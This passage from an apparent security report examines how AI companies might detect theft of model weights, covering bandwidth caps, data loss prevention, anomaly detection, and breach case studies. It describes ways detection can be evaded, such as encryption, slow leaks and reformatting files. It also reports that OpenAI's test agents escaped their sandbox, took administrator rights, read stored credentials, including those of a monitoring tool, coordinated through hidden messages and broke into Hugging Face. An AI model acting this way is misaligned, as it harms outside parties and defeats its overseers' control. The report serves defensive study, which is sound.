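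The requirement is less severe if the thief can't use the whole line. In Brown and colleagues' example, the thief controls one account in 500 and a tenth of the data in its answers, which leaves one bit in 5,000 for stolen weights. Of the 278 Mbit/s, that is 56 kbit/s, and a 3.6 TB model shrunk 16-fold would take about a year to leave. But this protection depends on the defender's ability to inspect the answers and keep the thief's accounts few, and a physical cap was supposed to make such skill unnecessary. (Rinberg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, propose checks that would put a limit on the hidden share.)

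A cap is much easier to work under if a company uses the model only internally, which is the main case Thiergart and colleagues consider. They expect the value of the most advanced models to come increasingly from automating the company's own research. Even 16 kbit/s carries more than 28 million words of uncompressed text a day, or over 5,000 words for each of 5,000 employees. Large data sets and other models would be too big to transfer at that rate, so the work that produces and uses them would have to stay inside the enclave.

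Training across several sites is harder to reconcile with a cap than either use. The sites have to exchange weight updates, and in the simplest method each update contains one number for every parameter, so it is about as large as the model. For a 1 TB model, one update would take a year under a cap of 0.25 Mbit/s. Sending one a day would need 93 Mbit/s, and a thief with access to that line could take the whole model in a day. Compression would help, but even at one update a day it would have to shrink the traffic 365-fold to fit under the cap.

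Thiergart and colleagues accept this consequence. Their draft requires each enclave to be in a single building, prohibits direct network connections between enclaves, and requires anything too large for the cap to travel on encrypted physical media. They admit that training across sites may be infeasible under these rules and have asked for ideas. They suggest one themselves, which they call speculative: the sites could train separately and exchange updates once a day on hand-carried drives.

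## How well have data loss prevention and network monitoring caught data leaving?

A cap on outgoing data gives the defender more time, but unless the cap is low enough to prevent the theft by itself, somebody still has to notice that weights are leaving. Companies mostly use two kinds of tool for this. Data loss prevention (DLP) software inspects files and traffic to block or report sensitive data leaving the organisation, but it works only if it can recognise the data. Anomaly detection, which RAND asks for from SL3 upwards, works only if the theft looks different from everyday traffic.

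### How data loss prevention works

A company can run data loss prevention software on its laptops and servers, in its mail system and at the network edge, where traffic passes to the internet. The software works in much the same way in each place. It can check files copied from a laptop to a USB drive, messages and attachments in the mail system, and uploads at the network edge.

1. The company decides which data is sensitive and writes rules for it.
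2. When a file or message is about to leave, the software opens it, unpacks any archive and extracts the content.
3. The software compares the content with the rules.
4. If there is a match, it blocks the transfer, asks the user for a reason or only makes a record, depending on the rule.
5. It sends an alert to the security staff, who decide whether the match is a theft.

The comparison in the third step can use patterns, fingerprints or labels.

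| Method | What the software compares | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern | text in a known format, such as a 16-digit card number | data without a fixed format, or in encrypted form |
| Fingerprint | short codes calculated from a file or its pieces, checked against codes for files the company has registered | files nobody registered; copies that differ in every piece |
| Label | a tag on the file, such as "confidential" | files that never had a tag or have lost it |

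Pattern matching causes many false alarms. The last digit of a card number is calculated from the others, so software can check it and discard most numbers that aren't card numbers. But one in ten random 16-digit numbers still passes this check, so a long list of order numbers can look like a list of stolen card numbers.

The numbers in a weight file have no such format, so fingerprints suit them better. If the company registers a fingerprint of every piece of the file, the software can recognise even a single piece in an upload. But encryption changes every piece, as does the kind of compression Brown and colleagues tested, so the fingerprints no longer match.

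### How network anomaly detection works

Anomaly detection usually starts from connection records, which list the machine that made each connection, the address it contacted, the time and the bytes sent in each direction. Over some weeks, the software estimates the normal range for each machine or user. It then scores new activity by how far it falls outside that range and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold set by the company. An analyst then has to work out whether the cause is a theft, a new backup job or a busy day.

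Suppose a server normally sends 30 to 50 GB a day to the same few addresses, always during office hours, and the company sets the threshold at 60 GB. A thief who sends 200 GB in one night would stand out for both volume and timing, but one who adds 5 GB a day during office hours would stay below the threshold. Software that also checks destinations could catch the slower thief if the data goes to an address the server has never contacted.

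Connection records don't include the content of the traffic, so this method works even when that content is encrypted. DLP at the network edge has to read the content. Since most web traffic is encrypted, an inspection device has to decrypt it, check it and encrypt it again, which requires valid digital certificates.

Neither tool can detect data leaving by a route it doesn't cover. A device at the network edge can't detect files being copied to a USB drive, and the attackers who used BRICKSTORM hid on appliances that couldn't run ordinary security software. Anomaly detection also needs a stable baseline. If a company doubles the number of its servers every few months, last month's traffic is a poor guide to this month's. If a thief was already sending data during the learning period, that traffic becomes part of the baseline. Unless the software blocks transfers itself, an alarm is useful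 only if somebody acts on it.

### Equifax: a device that couldn't read the traffic

GAO's *Data Protection* (2018), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes how thieves took records of at least 145.5 million people in 2017 from Equifax, a company that sells credit reports. On 13 May, they used a known flaw in a web server to enter a portal where people dispute errors in their credit reports. They found unencrypted passwords and used them to get from the portal's 3 databases into 48 others. They then sent the data out in small batches over ordinary encrypted web connections.

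Equifax had a device for inspecting this traffic, but one of its certificates had expired, so encrypted traffic passed through uninspected. On 29 July, an administrator doing routine checks renewed the certificate, which restarted inspection, and recognised signs of an intrusion the same day. By then the theft had gone on for about 76 days.

Official accounts disagree about how long the inspection had been off. GAO, relying on Equifax's documents and staff, says the certificate expired about ten months before the breach, which would be the summer of 2016. The House Oversight Committee (2018) says the device had been inactive for 19 months, which points to the end of 2015. On either date, inspection had stopped long before the thieves arrived, so *D* depended on when somebody would notice the expired certificate, however good the device was at recognising thefts.

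*Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018) reports that Equifax had let more than 300 certificates expire, including 79 for monitoring domains critical to the business.

The device also helped the thieves because it was designed to let through encrypted traffic it couldn't inspect. If it had blocked that traffic, customers would have complained and Equifax would have found the fault within hours. A company that sells a service online has good reason to let uninspected traffic through, because a forgotten certificate would otherwise shut down its business. Blocking such traffic is safer for machines that hold model weights.

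Equifax could have noticed the theft without decrypting anything. The thieves ran about 9,000 database queries, or nearly 120 a day, which GAO says is many more than normal operations would need. The House Oversight Committee reports that only 265 of them found unencrypted personal data. A simple limit on queries, which Equifax lacked, might have exposed the thieves while they were still searching.

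Equifax responded fairly quickly once inspection resumed. It blocked several internet addresses on the first day, but suspicious activity continued, so it took the whole portal offline on 30 July. That would still be too slow to stop a thief copying weights at 1 Gbit/s, who would need 2.2 hours to copy a terabyte. Blocking addresses also does little to stop a transfer if the thief can switch to others.

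### Target: alarms that nobody acted on

At Target, an American retail chain, the software raised the alarm in time. The main official account is the Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014). The committee's majority staff wrote it from press reports and security companies' analyses before Target had finished its own investigation, so some details may be wrong.

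| Date in 2013 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 November | Thieves enter Target's network, reportedly with a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor |
| about 28 November | Antivirus software detects malicious behaviour on a server |
| 30 November | Thieves install malware for sending out card data; FireEye's software raises urgent alerts |
| 2 December | Stolen data begins to leave; thieves update the malware around midnight, causing more alerts |
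| 12 December | The US Department of Justice tells Target about the breach |
| 15 December | Target confirms the breach and removes most of the malware |

*Details of the Target Credit Card Breach* (Schneier, 2014) quotes a Bloomberg Businessweek report that the alarms went off before any card data had left Target's network. The committee's dates support this for the 30 November alerts, but the later alerts may have come after the first data had left. Counted from the installation of the malware, *D* was almost zero and *R* was 15 days. The thieves took the details of about 40 million cards and personal information on up to 70 million customers.

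Target's chief financial officer testified that the company also had DLP tools, but all the alarms in the committee's account came from software that looks for malware. The thieves sent the data out unencrypted by a standard file transfer method, which should have been among the easier cases for DLP to catch. Perhaps the tools didn't cover that route, or they raised alarms that never became public.

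The volume of data would have given Target little warning. The thieves' Russia-based server collected 11 GB over two weeks, and they sent data only between 10:00 and 18:00, when the stores were busy. That averages about 220 kbit/s during those hours, which is hardly noticeable on a large retailer's network. An alert for large transfers at night would not have caught the theft.

The destination was more revealing, because FireEye's software reportedly identified the servers that the malware would send the data to. The committee suggests that Target could have allowed file transfers only to approved servers. This would have worked better than blocking Russian addresses, because other accounts mention servers in Miami and Brazil.

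FireEye's software could also delete malware automatically, but Target's security staff had switched this function off. Two experts told Reuters that the vast majority of FireEye's customers did the same, because the function often mistook harmless data for malware and could halt email and web traffic (*Target ignored its own warning system*, 2014).

Target's staff may have dismissed the alerts for the same reason. The alerts had the generic name "malware.binary", and the committee thinks staff could have taken them for false alarms if the system raised many. At another retailer, Neiman Marcus, staff ignored almost 60,000 alarms during a breach, thinking they were false, according to *Target ignored its own warning system*. We can't judge how careless Target's staff were without knowing how many other alerts they received that week, and the committee doesn't give a number.

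### When monitoring worked

The Equifax theft is also evidence that traffic inspection can work. Inspection missed the thieves for 76 days while it couldn't read their traffic, then exposed them within a day once it could. An administrator was looking at the results as they came in, and Equifax was willing to take a public service offline. The administrator noticed system commands that weren't part of normal operations, rather than the amount of data leaving.

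Monitoring also had some success at the law firm in CrowdStrike's 2026 report, where analysts noticed the theft while files were still leaving. The firewall had blocked the thieves earlier, but this delayed them very little because the firm still allowed files to be sent to Google Drive. CrowdStrike sells the service that detected the theft, so it has reason to publicise this case.

Documented successes like these are rare, but their rarity is weak evidence of how often monitoring works. When a company blocks a theft, no customer loses data, so the company has little reason to announce it and Congress has no reason to investigate. Tests are less biased because the tester can count both failed and successful attempts.

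### A test at the Interior Department

The most informative independent test comes from the US Interior Department's Office of Inspector General. *The U.S. Department of the Interior Needs To Better Protect Data Stored* (2024) describes how inspectors spent a week trying to steal invented personal records from a copy of a cloud system that the department classed as a high-value asset. The copy had the same security controls as the original, and using it avoided disrupting anyone's work. The inspectors worked from an account without special privileges and installed no extra tools.

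The inspectors ran more than 100 tests using well-known techniques, with sets of 100, 1,000 or 10,000 records. The records followed the rules for real personal data so that security tools would treat them as genuine. During the tests, they watched the department's logs and incident tracker to see whether anyone noticed. The department could have cut off the inspectors' machine at any time, which would have ended the test.

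The DLP software blocked none of the attempts, and no analyst recognised them as malicious. The inspectors designed the last test to set off an alarm, sending out a gigabyte of data without trying to avoid detection, but nobody noticed that either. The department had never run the regular tests of its DLP controls that federal standards require.

One control did work. The inspectors simulated an infected machine trying to contact servers known to belong to attackers, and either the department or CISA blocked every one of dozens of attempts. This control only compares addresses with a list, so it offers no protection against a thief who rents a new server or uses a popular storage service.

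This result shows that an organisation can own DLP software for years without knowing that it doesn't work. But it covers only one system at one department, chosen because it held important data, so it isn't a measure of how often DLP fails elsewhere.

### Picus's simulated attacks

Picus Security, which sells software for simulating attacks, publishes figures from many more organisations in its annual *Blue Report*. Customers run the simulated attacks against their own live systems, and Picus records whether their security tools blocked each attack, logged it or raised an alert.

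| Report | Data thefts blocked | All simulated attacks blocked | Number of simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 9% | 69% | — |
| 2025 | 3% | 62% | over 160 million |
| 2026 | 7% | 69% | over 338 million |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from SiliconANGLE (2025), which reports that data theft was the type of attack tools blocked least often for three years in a row. The company's own press release, in AAP's *Picus Security Finds 46% of Enterprise Passwords Vulnerable to Cracking*, also gives 3% for 2025. The 2026 figures are from Mitchell (2026), in *Picus report finds gaps in post-compromise defence*. (Mitchell writes that the blocking rate for data theft "remained at 7%", but it had more than doubled from the year before.)

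Picus has an interest in low scores because they help sell its tests. Its customers also aren't a random sample of companies. They pay to have their defences tested, so they may be better protected than most, or they may have started testing because they knew of problems. The large number of simulations, 338 million, doesn't correct for this because they were all run at these companies.

The simulations may also make DLP look worse than it is. A company that uses fingerprints registers its own files, and fingerprint matching won't block an invented test file that nobody registered. The company's software could therefore block few test files but a much larger share of the files the company cares about. How much this matters depends on what data the simulations send and which rules each customer uses.

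The percentages in the table count only what the tools blocked automatically, but an analyst may still stop a theft after an alert. In 2026, the tools logged 58% of all simulated attacks and raised alerts for 14%, so roughly 44% were logged without an alert. If the alert rate was the same for data theft, the tools blocked or reported at most about one theft in five.

Part of the reason is poor upkeep of detection rules. Underhill (2026), in *Picus Blue Report Reveals Persistent Detection Gaps*, reports that performance issues caused 49% of rule failures, up from 24% a year earlier. Log collection problems caused another 41%. Much of the equipment for detecting attacks was therefore in place but didn't work properly, as at Equifax.

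The tools did much better against conspicuous attacks. They blocked about 90% of attempts to move to another machine by one common method, but only about 10% of attempts to explore the network quietly and collect data. A patient thief would mostly be exploring and collecting, so the overall rate of 69% is far too high for that kind of theft.

The 7% shouldn't be applied separately to each piece of a stolen file, because a tool that misses the first piece will probably miss the rest. The Interior Department's inspectors got 100 tests past the software because it didn't recognise their methods at all. If each test had had a separate 7% chance of being blocked, they would have had less than one chance in a thousand of getting all 100 through. Separate chances would also mean that a thief who sent the weights in ten pieces had a 52% chance of having at least one blocked. Since the chances aren't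 separate, splitting up a theft doesn't necessarily make it riskier.

### Why learned detection was slow to leave the laboratory

Most of these tools depend on someone having written a suitable rule. Learned anomaly detection might catch a theft that no rule describes. In their 2010 paper *Outside the Closed World*, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why hardly anyone used anomaly detection of this kind in practice after many years of research. They argued that finding intruders is harder than the tasks at which machine learning had succeeded.

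Machine learning is good at recognising things that resemble its training examples. A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary messages. An anomaly detector has plenty of normal traffic to learn from but few or no examples of the attack it is meant to find. It therefore has to flag anything unfamiliar as suspicious, and unfamiliar events happen all the time because network traffic is so varied.

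Mistakes also do more harm in network monitoring than in an online shop, where a bad recommendation hardly matters. Each false alarm takes up an analyst's time, and a single missed attack can be a disaster. Even a correct alarm may not help much. If the software reports only that a server's traffic is unusual, the analyst still has to find out why, and the cause is often harmless. Sommer and Paxson call this problem the semantic gap.

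They also found that researchers had trouble testing their systems properly. Real company traffic contains private information, so few organisations share it, and a system that does well on artificial traffic may fail on a real network. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2022), Daniel Arp and colleagues reviewed later research from leading security conferences and found that flaws such as testing only under laboratory conditions were still widespread.

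Anomaly detection has since become a common commercial product, but its popularity doesn't show that it catches thefts. In CISA's SILENTSHIELD exercise, the tested agency's tools failed to flag 8 GB of continuous traffic. Picus's 14% alert rate covers all of its customers' detection tools, whether or not they use machine learning, so it doesn't measure how well the machine-learning tools work on their own.

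Sommer and Paxson advised researchers to use the method to look for one specific kind of attack in a setting they understand well, rather than for anything unusual on a whole network. Detecting model weight theft is closer to this kind of task than most security problems are.

### Are weights an easier case?

Most companies have sensitive data in thousands of places, and employees send some of it to outsiders every day for good reasons. Equifax, for example, sells credit information about people, so records routinely leave its network. An AI company keeps its secret weights in a small number of very large files, knows where they are and rarely needs to send them to anyone else.

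The company can therefore write much stricter rules for weight files. For example, it can raise an alarm whenever a program other than the normal inference software opens one. This alarm would come while the thief is still preparing the copy, and it works even if the thief later encrypts or compresses the file. But servers read the whole file every time they start, so a thief who gains control of the inference software could avoid the alarm. The rule is also harder to apply to unfinished models, which researchers copy and test as part of their work.

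A strict rule is possible for destinations too. The company can't list every address its answers may go to, because its customers are all over the world, but it can make the inference servers send everything through a gateway and block their connections to any other address. The thief then has to get through the gateway as well, or hide the weights in the model's answers.

Traffic volume is a poor warning sign inside an AI data centre. A thief who moves a terabyte from one machine to another over a day uses 93 Mbit/s, less than a thousandth of a 100 Gbit/s connection. An alarm for large transfers would go off constantly, because training regularly produces transfers about as large as the model and new servers need complete copies of the weights.

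Traffic volume is more useful for detecting theft at the boundary with the internet, especially for a service that sends only text. In Brown and colleagues' example, answers to 100 million users averaged 278 Mbit/s. A thief who sent out a terabyte in a day would raise that by a third. If the thief first compressed the terabyte 16-fold and sent it over a month, the increase would be less than a tenth of a percent. In a service that also sends images and video, even the faster theft could go unnoticed.

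Some legitimate transfers look like theft. A company that runs its model in several data centres has to send them complete copies of each new version. A thief could wait for one of these transfers or imitate one. But they are few and planned in advance, so the company can require approval for each one, with a named destination, and block all others.

The thefts at Equifax and Target are limited evidence about weight theft because they involved much less data than a theft of weights would. The Target thieves took 11 GB, and the Equifax thieves would have taken about 146 GB if they took a kilobyte on each person. A terabyte leaving a network is harder to miss, although one of APT1's victims missed more than six terabytes. The tests at the Interior Department and by Picus don't fill this gap in the evidence, because recognising a gigabyte of personal records is very different from recognising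 a weight file.

Having to cover only a few files and a few approved destinations could help most by speeding up the response. Target's staff had switched off FireEye's automatic deletion because it interrupted too much harmless work for FireEye's customers in general. A narrower rule should cause far fewer false alarms, so a company could let the software block the transfer without waiting for an analyst. That would cut *R* from hours or days to seconds.

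Such a rule still has to be working on the day of the theft, and a certificate could expire at an AI company as one did at Equifax. Regular testing, which the Interior Department neglected, is the remedy. Each week, staff could register a dummy file about the size of the weights and try to send it through every exit, including those that are supposed to be closed. If the file gets out, or if nobody responds to the alarm, the company learns of the fault within a week.

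## Have AI companies noticed unauthorised activity leaving their own systems?

AI companies have noticed some unauthorised activity leaving their systems, but usually late, and in the best-documented cases outside information helped. No company appears to have publicly confirmed that an intruder copied a closed frontier model's weights out of its network. The direct evidence therefore comes from leaked weights, thefts of other secrets, and tests in which companies' own AI agents reached the internet and broke into outside systems.

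### Leaks that became public

The two leaks that RAND counts became known because somebody published the files. Meta began sharing its LLaMA model with approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later a download link appeared on a public forum. In January 2024, an employee of an early Mistral customer posted a lower-precision copy of a Mistral model online. Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak within days.

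We can learn little about detection from either case. The Mistral copy came from a customer, and the LLaMA copy probably came from a researcher to whom Meta had given access, so monitoring the owners' networks would hardly have helped. The companies found out quickly only because the leakers wanted other people to have the files, and a thief who kept the weights private would not have alerted them in this way.

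In early 2023, a hacker also got into an internal forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work, and took details about the company's technology. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023 and concluded that the hacker hadn't reached the systems where it builds its models. The public learned of the intrusion from the press in July 2024, 15 months after the staff did. OpenAI hasn't said when the hacker got in or how it found out, so we can't calculate how long detection took. But if a company can keep an intrusion from the public for over a year, the lack of a confirmed weight theft is only weak evidence that none has happened.

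### Linwei Ding at Google

The longest delay with known dates involves Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), he began uploading confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account on 21 May 2022 and continued from time to time until 2 May 2023. Google discovered the uploads on or about 29 December 2023, 587 days after the first and almost eight months after the last.

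Google had data loss prevention software and logged employees' file transfers. Ding copied text from the source files into the Notes application on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDF files and uploaded them to Google's own cloud service. TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* quotes the Justice Department as saying this was how he evaded the software. A label on the original file wouldn't have carried over to a new note, and a fingerprint of the original wouldn't have matched the PDF. The destination may not have looked suspicious either, since it belonged to Google.

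Google's monitoring did catch a later upload within six days. Ding sent more files to a second personal account on 2 December 2023, and by 8 December an investigator had questioned him. Ding told the investigator that he wanted a record of his work and had no plans to leave. He signed a statement that he had deleted everything, and he kept his job and his access.

Google apparently didn't look through his older transfers until three weeks later, after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his own AI company. Google then locked his laptop, searched his network history and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. If Google had kept only the usual 90 days of logs, the search would have found nothing.

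The Justice Department says that Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before leaving Google, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding*. He had already signed the statement by then, whether we count back from his resignation on 26 December or from his planned last day, 5 January. The FBI searched his home on 6 January, the day before his flight to Beijing.

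The first indictment lists more than 500 files, and a second one in 2025 lists more than 1,000. In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, as the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* reports. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors hadn't shown that Ding knew his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

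Ding took documents about chips and software, and nobody has accused him of taking weights. He pasted material into notes, which wouldn't work for a terabyte of weights. A researcher with legitimate access to the weights would need another method and would have to move far more data than Ding did. The case is better evidence of how a company responds after it detects something, because Google had caught him once and accepted his explanation.

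### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The most precisely dated case comes from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. The agents were looking for material that would help them solve ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit security flaws. The test environment was supposed to have no direct internet connection, but the agents got out through an internal server that supplied them with software packages. OpenAI's technical report gives many of the times to the minute.

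| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the package server | A team notices disallowed internet access at about this time; the activity continues |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about scanning inside the research network | Staff trace it to the test and advise that it needn't stop |
| 5 July | An alert follows a failure of the package server | Staff find that agents had gained administrator rights, and take the server offline the same day |
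| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again, less than two days after OpenAI rebuilt the server | — |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | — |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by an unknown party | OpenAI asks the next day whether the attack affected its own data there |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool raises an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI's systems | Staff begin stopping the tests five and a half hours later |
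| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face compare evidence | OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible |

*D* was eleven and a half days counting from the agents' return to the internet on 8 July, or a little over eight days counting from when they first got data out of Hugging Face's servers. By then, the break-in at Hugging Face had been over for almost a week.

Even that alert came from unusual requests to the systems that manage identities and permissions inside OpenAI, not from the outgoing activity. OpenAI writes that the agents' actions in those systems played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's internal systems alone that day, the company might have taken longer to find out.

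OpenAI also needed Hugging Face's help to make the connection. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the attack, and had come across the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside account. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, OpenAI's public statement came five days after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it.

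OpenAI had lost earlier opportunities to respond. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes them as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. On 27 June, the staff on call knew that agents were using the package server to leave messages for each other and to get into other parts of the network. Yet OpenAI writes that as late as 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant. The agency in the SILENTSHIELD exercise had the same weakness.

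The staff had an excuse that they wouldn't have at a weight store. ExploitGym asks agents to hack things, so alerts about hacking were to be expected, and staff who traced an alert to the test could think they had explained it.

The response on 19 July was much faster but still slow compared with the time needed to copy model weights. In the five and a half hours between the alert and the first attempts to stop the tests, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, and took control of one of the machines running the package server. A thief sending data at 1 Gbit/s could have copied 2.5 terabytes in that time.

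Almost all of these dates come from OpenAI's own account. OpenAI asked METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and Redwood Research to investigate only the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). That period excludes the missed signs of May and June, the response of 5 July and the alert of 19 July. Three investigators worked at OpenAI for six days in total and concentrated on how the agents behaved, according to their text as reposted by beSpacific (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were involved, each in a separate test environment. The independent review therefore confirms that a great deal happened before anyone intervened, but it wasn't designed to check how OpenAI's monitoring performed.

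### The victim was faster

Hugging Face did better than OpenAI. The agents first got data out of Hugging Face's servers early on 11 July, and the company cut off their access about two days later, on 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits its own AI tools with much of the detection and analysis. SecurityBrief UK describes an anomaly detection system that uses a language model to separate significant signals from routine activity. The system flagged the intrusion when it combined several of these signals.

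This is one of the few documented cases in which anomaly detection caught a real intruder, though the account comes from the company that built the system. The intruder also left more traces than most do. Investigators later reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, and a patient spy would leave far fewer.

Two days was still too long to prevent a theft. Before Hugging Face cut them off, the agents had downloaded four private code repositories and a private 731-megabyte dataset, which would take about six seconds to send at 1 Gbit/s.

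### Anthropic's cases

Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #78*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, that models from both OpenAI and Anthropic escaped internal testing and hacked companies. Anthropic disclosed its cases on 30 July 2026, three to four months after the earliest one in April. This delay is an upper limit for *D*, because a company may know about a breach before it announces it.

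### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's report describes changes to detection and response. The company is restricting outgoing connections from its research systems to approved destinations and adding software that monitors those connections for stolen data and unusual traffic volumes. It is also putting more sensors on individual machines, setting traps for intruders that resemble the honeypots RAND lists for SL3, and adding automated checks that the controls still work.

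OpenAI has also extended a system that looks for signs of misbehaviour in what models write as they reason and act. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting something worrying. Those staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is working on a way to stop tests automatically when nobody answers.

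This is a rare published deadline, and it allows about an hour from the first sign to a pause, close to CrowdStrike's 71 minutes. At 1 Gbit/s, a thief could send 450 GB in an hour, so a company that met the target would stop the theft of a 500 GB model shortly before it was complete, if the first sign came as the transfer began. The rule that staff must pause unless they can rule out a problem may matter more than the deadline, because on 27 June they let the test continue after finding an explanation.

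OpenAI claims that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That would have been at most about two days after the agents reached the internet on 8 July. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI made it after studying what the agents had done, and a system can be tuned to recognise a known incident. The claim also applies only to AI agents, because the software reads their written reasoning, and a human thief who logs in with a stolen password leaves no such record.

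### Would they notice weights leaving?

None of these cases shows whether a company would notice someone copying terabytes from a weight store. The agents' activity started in research systems where OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. The agents also sent out small requests and downloaded what they found, so much of the data, including the 731-megabyte dataset, entered OpenAI's network rather than leaving it. A working alarm for large outgoing transfers could therefore have missed the attack.

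Companies may guard their weight stores much more closely than their test systems. Anthropic, for example, limits outgoing bandwidth from the environments that hold its weights. But the agents at OpenAI got from a test environment to a service that stored the company's secrets, so weak monitoring in a less important system can give an intruder time to work towards a more important one.

A weight theft might also take longer to discover than these cases did, because there may be no outsider to help. Hugging Face had its own reasons to investigate and its own logs to compare with OpenAI's. When a thief sends weights to a rented server, there is no break-in at a second company that would lead it to alert the first. Ding exposed himself by looking for investors in public, which a foreign intelligence service wouldn't need to do.

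### How secure are AI companies now?

No AI company publishes an independent rating on RAND's scale. The clearest public estimate comes from Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the task force behind the draft SL5 standard. In a May 2025 talk (Thiergart, 2025, *Security*), she placed most leading AI companies at the end of SL2 and on their way to a solid SL3, with perhaps a few very advanced ones starting on SL4. Some others seemed much further behind.

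Thiergart presented this as a personal estimate and noted that companies don't state their level publicly. The task force has about 40 people from across the industry, so the estimate is an informed guess, but outsiders can't check it. It is also more than a year old. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections took effect the same month as the estimate, and OpenAI's changes came later.

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard fits the estimate fairly well, because it leaves out some of the insiders whom SL3 is meant to stop.

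If Thiergart was right, many companies in 2025 were only beginning to introduce SL3's automated anomaly detection, but they should already have had SL2's round-the-clock response team. OpenAI had staff on call on 27 June 2026, who investigated the alert and let the test run. A company can therefore meet this kind of requirement and still have a long *R*.

Thiergart also said in the talk that some developers still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops, though this was likely to become less common. Limits on a data centre's outgoing traffic don't protect those copies, because a thief could steal one from a laptop without reaching an inference server.

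## Why is a slow leak hard to tell from ordinary traffic, and can checking a model's answers help?

A company that searches its outgoing traffic for stolen weights is looking for something extremely rare. Suppose a network handles ten million connections a day, one of which is malicious, and a detector catches 99% of malicious connections but wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. On a typical day it flags the malicious connection and about 10,000 harmless ones, so an alarm picked at random has about a one in 10,000 chance of being real. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, the company needs over a hundred analysts on eight-hour shifts to check a day's alarms.

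Ignoring how rare the malicious connections are is an example of the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that a detector's false-alarm rate limits its usefulness more than its ability to catch intruders does. In the example, perfect detection would add only one true alarm every hundred days. To make half of the alarms true, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate from one in a thousand to about one in ten million. In a later version of the paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson warns that rates this low may be unattainable in some cases.

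A company can't investigate every alarm, but a detector is useless if its alarms are ignored. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" for deciding when to respond. Waiting helps because the number of false alarms depends on how many separate judgements the detector makes. A company with 1,000 servers and 10 million connections a day could judge each server once a day instead of judging every connection. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, this would cut false alarms from 10,000 a day to one. But each judgement would come only at the end of the day, and by then a thief sending data at 1 Gbit/s could have copied more than ten terabytes.

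### Adding up small excesses

A slow leak may never produce a connection, or even a day of traffic, that looks suspicious by itself. Suppose a server sends an average of 100 GB a day, and the daily total typically varies by 5 GB either way (its standard deviation). If a thief adds 1 GB a day, nobody could detect it from one day's total.

Over *n* days, the thief's data adds up to *n* GB. If ordinary traffic varies independently from day to day, the ups and downs partly cancel out, and the typical variation in the total grows only to 5√*n* GB. After 225 days, the thief has added 225 GB, which is three times the typical variation of 75 GB. An excess that large would occur by chance in only about one in 740 such periods, so the defender could reasonably raise an alarm.

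| Leak per day | Days until the excess is three times the typical variation | Data gone by then |
|---|---|---|
| 5 GB | 9 | 45 GB |
| 2 GB | 56 | 113 GB |
| 1 GB | 225 | 225 GB |
| 0.5 GB | 900 | 450 GB |

Adding up evidence over time catches leaks that a daily check would miss, but slower leaks take longer to catch. If the thief halves the leak rate, the defender needs four times as long to notice, and by then the thief has taken twice as much data as they would have at the faster rate.

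The table also assumes that the defender checks only once. In practice the defender doesn't know when a theft began and wants to check every day, and each check can raise a false alarm. Even on a single server, a daily test with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% has a 31% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Sequential detection methods keep a running score and limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole period.

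Suppose 10% of a server's harmless answers show some warning sign, and 20% do when the server is leaking. The score starts at 1. A leaking server is twice as likely to give an answer with the sign, so the defender multiplies the score by 2 for each one. It is slightly less likely to give an answer without the sign (80% against 90%), so the defender multiplies the score by 8/9 for each of those. On harmless traffic the average multiplier is 1, because 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a score like this has at most a one in 200 chance of reaching 200 on harmless traffic, no matter how long the defender watches.

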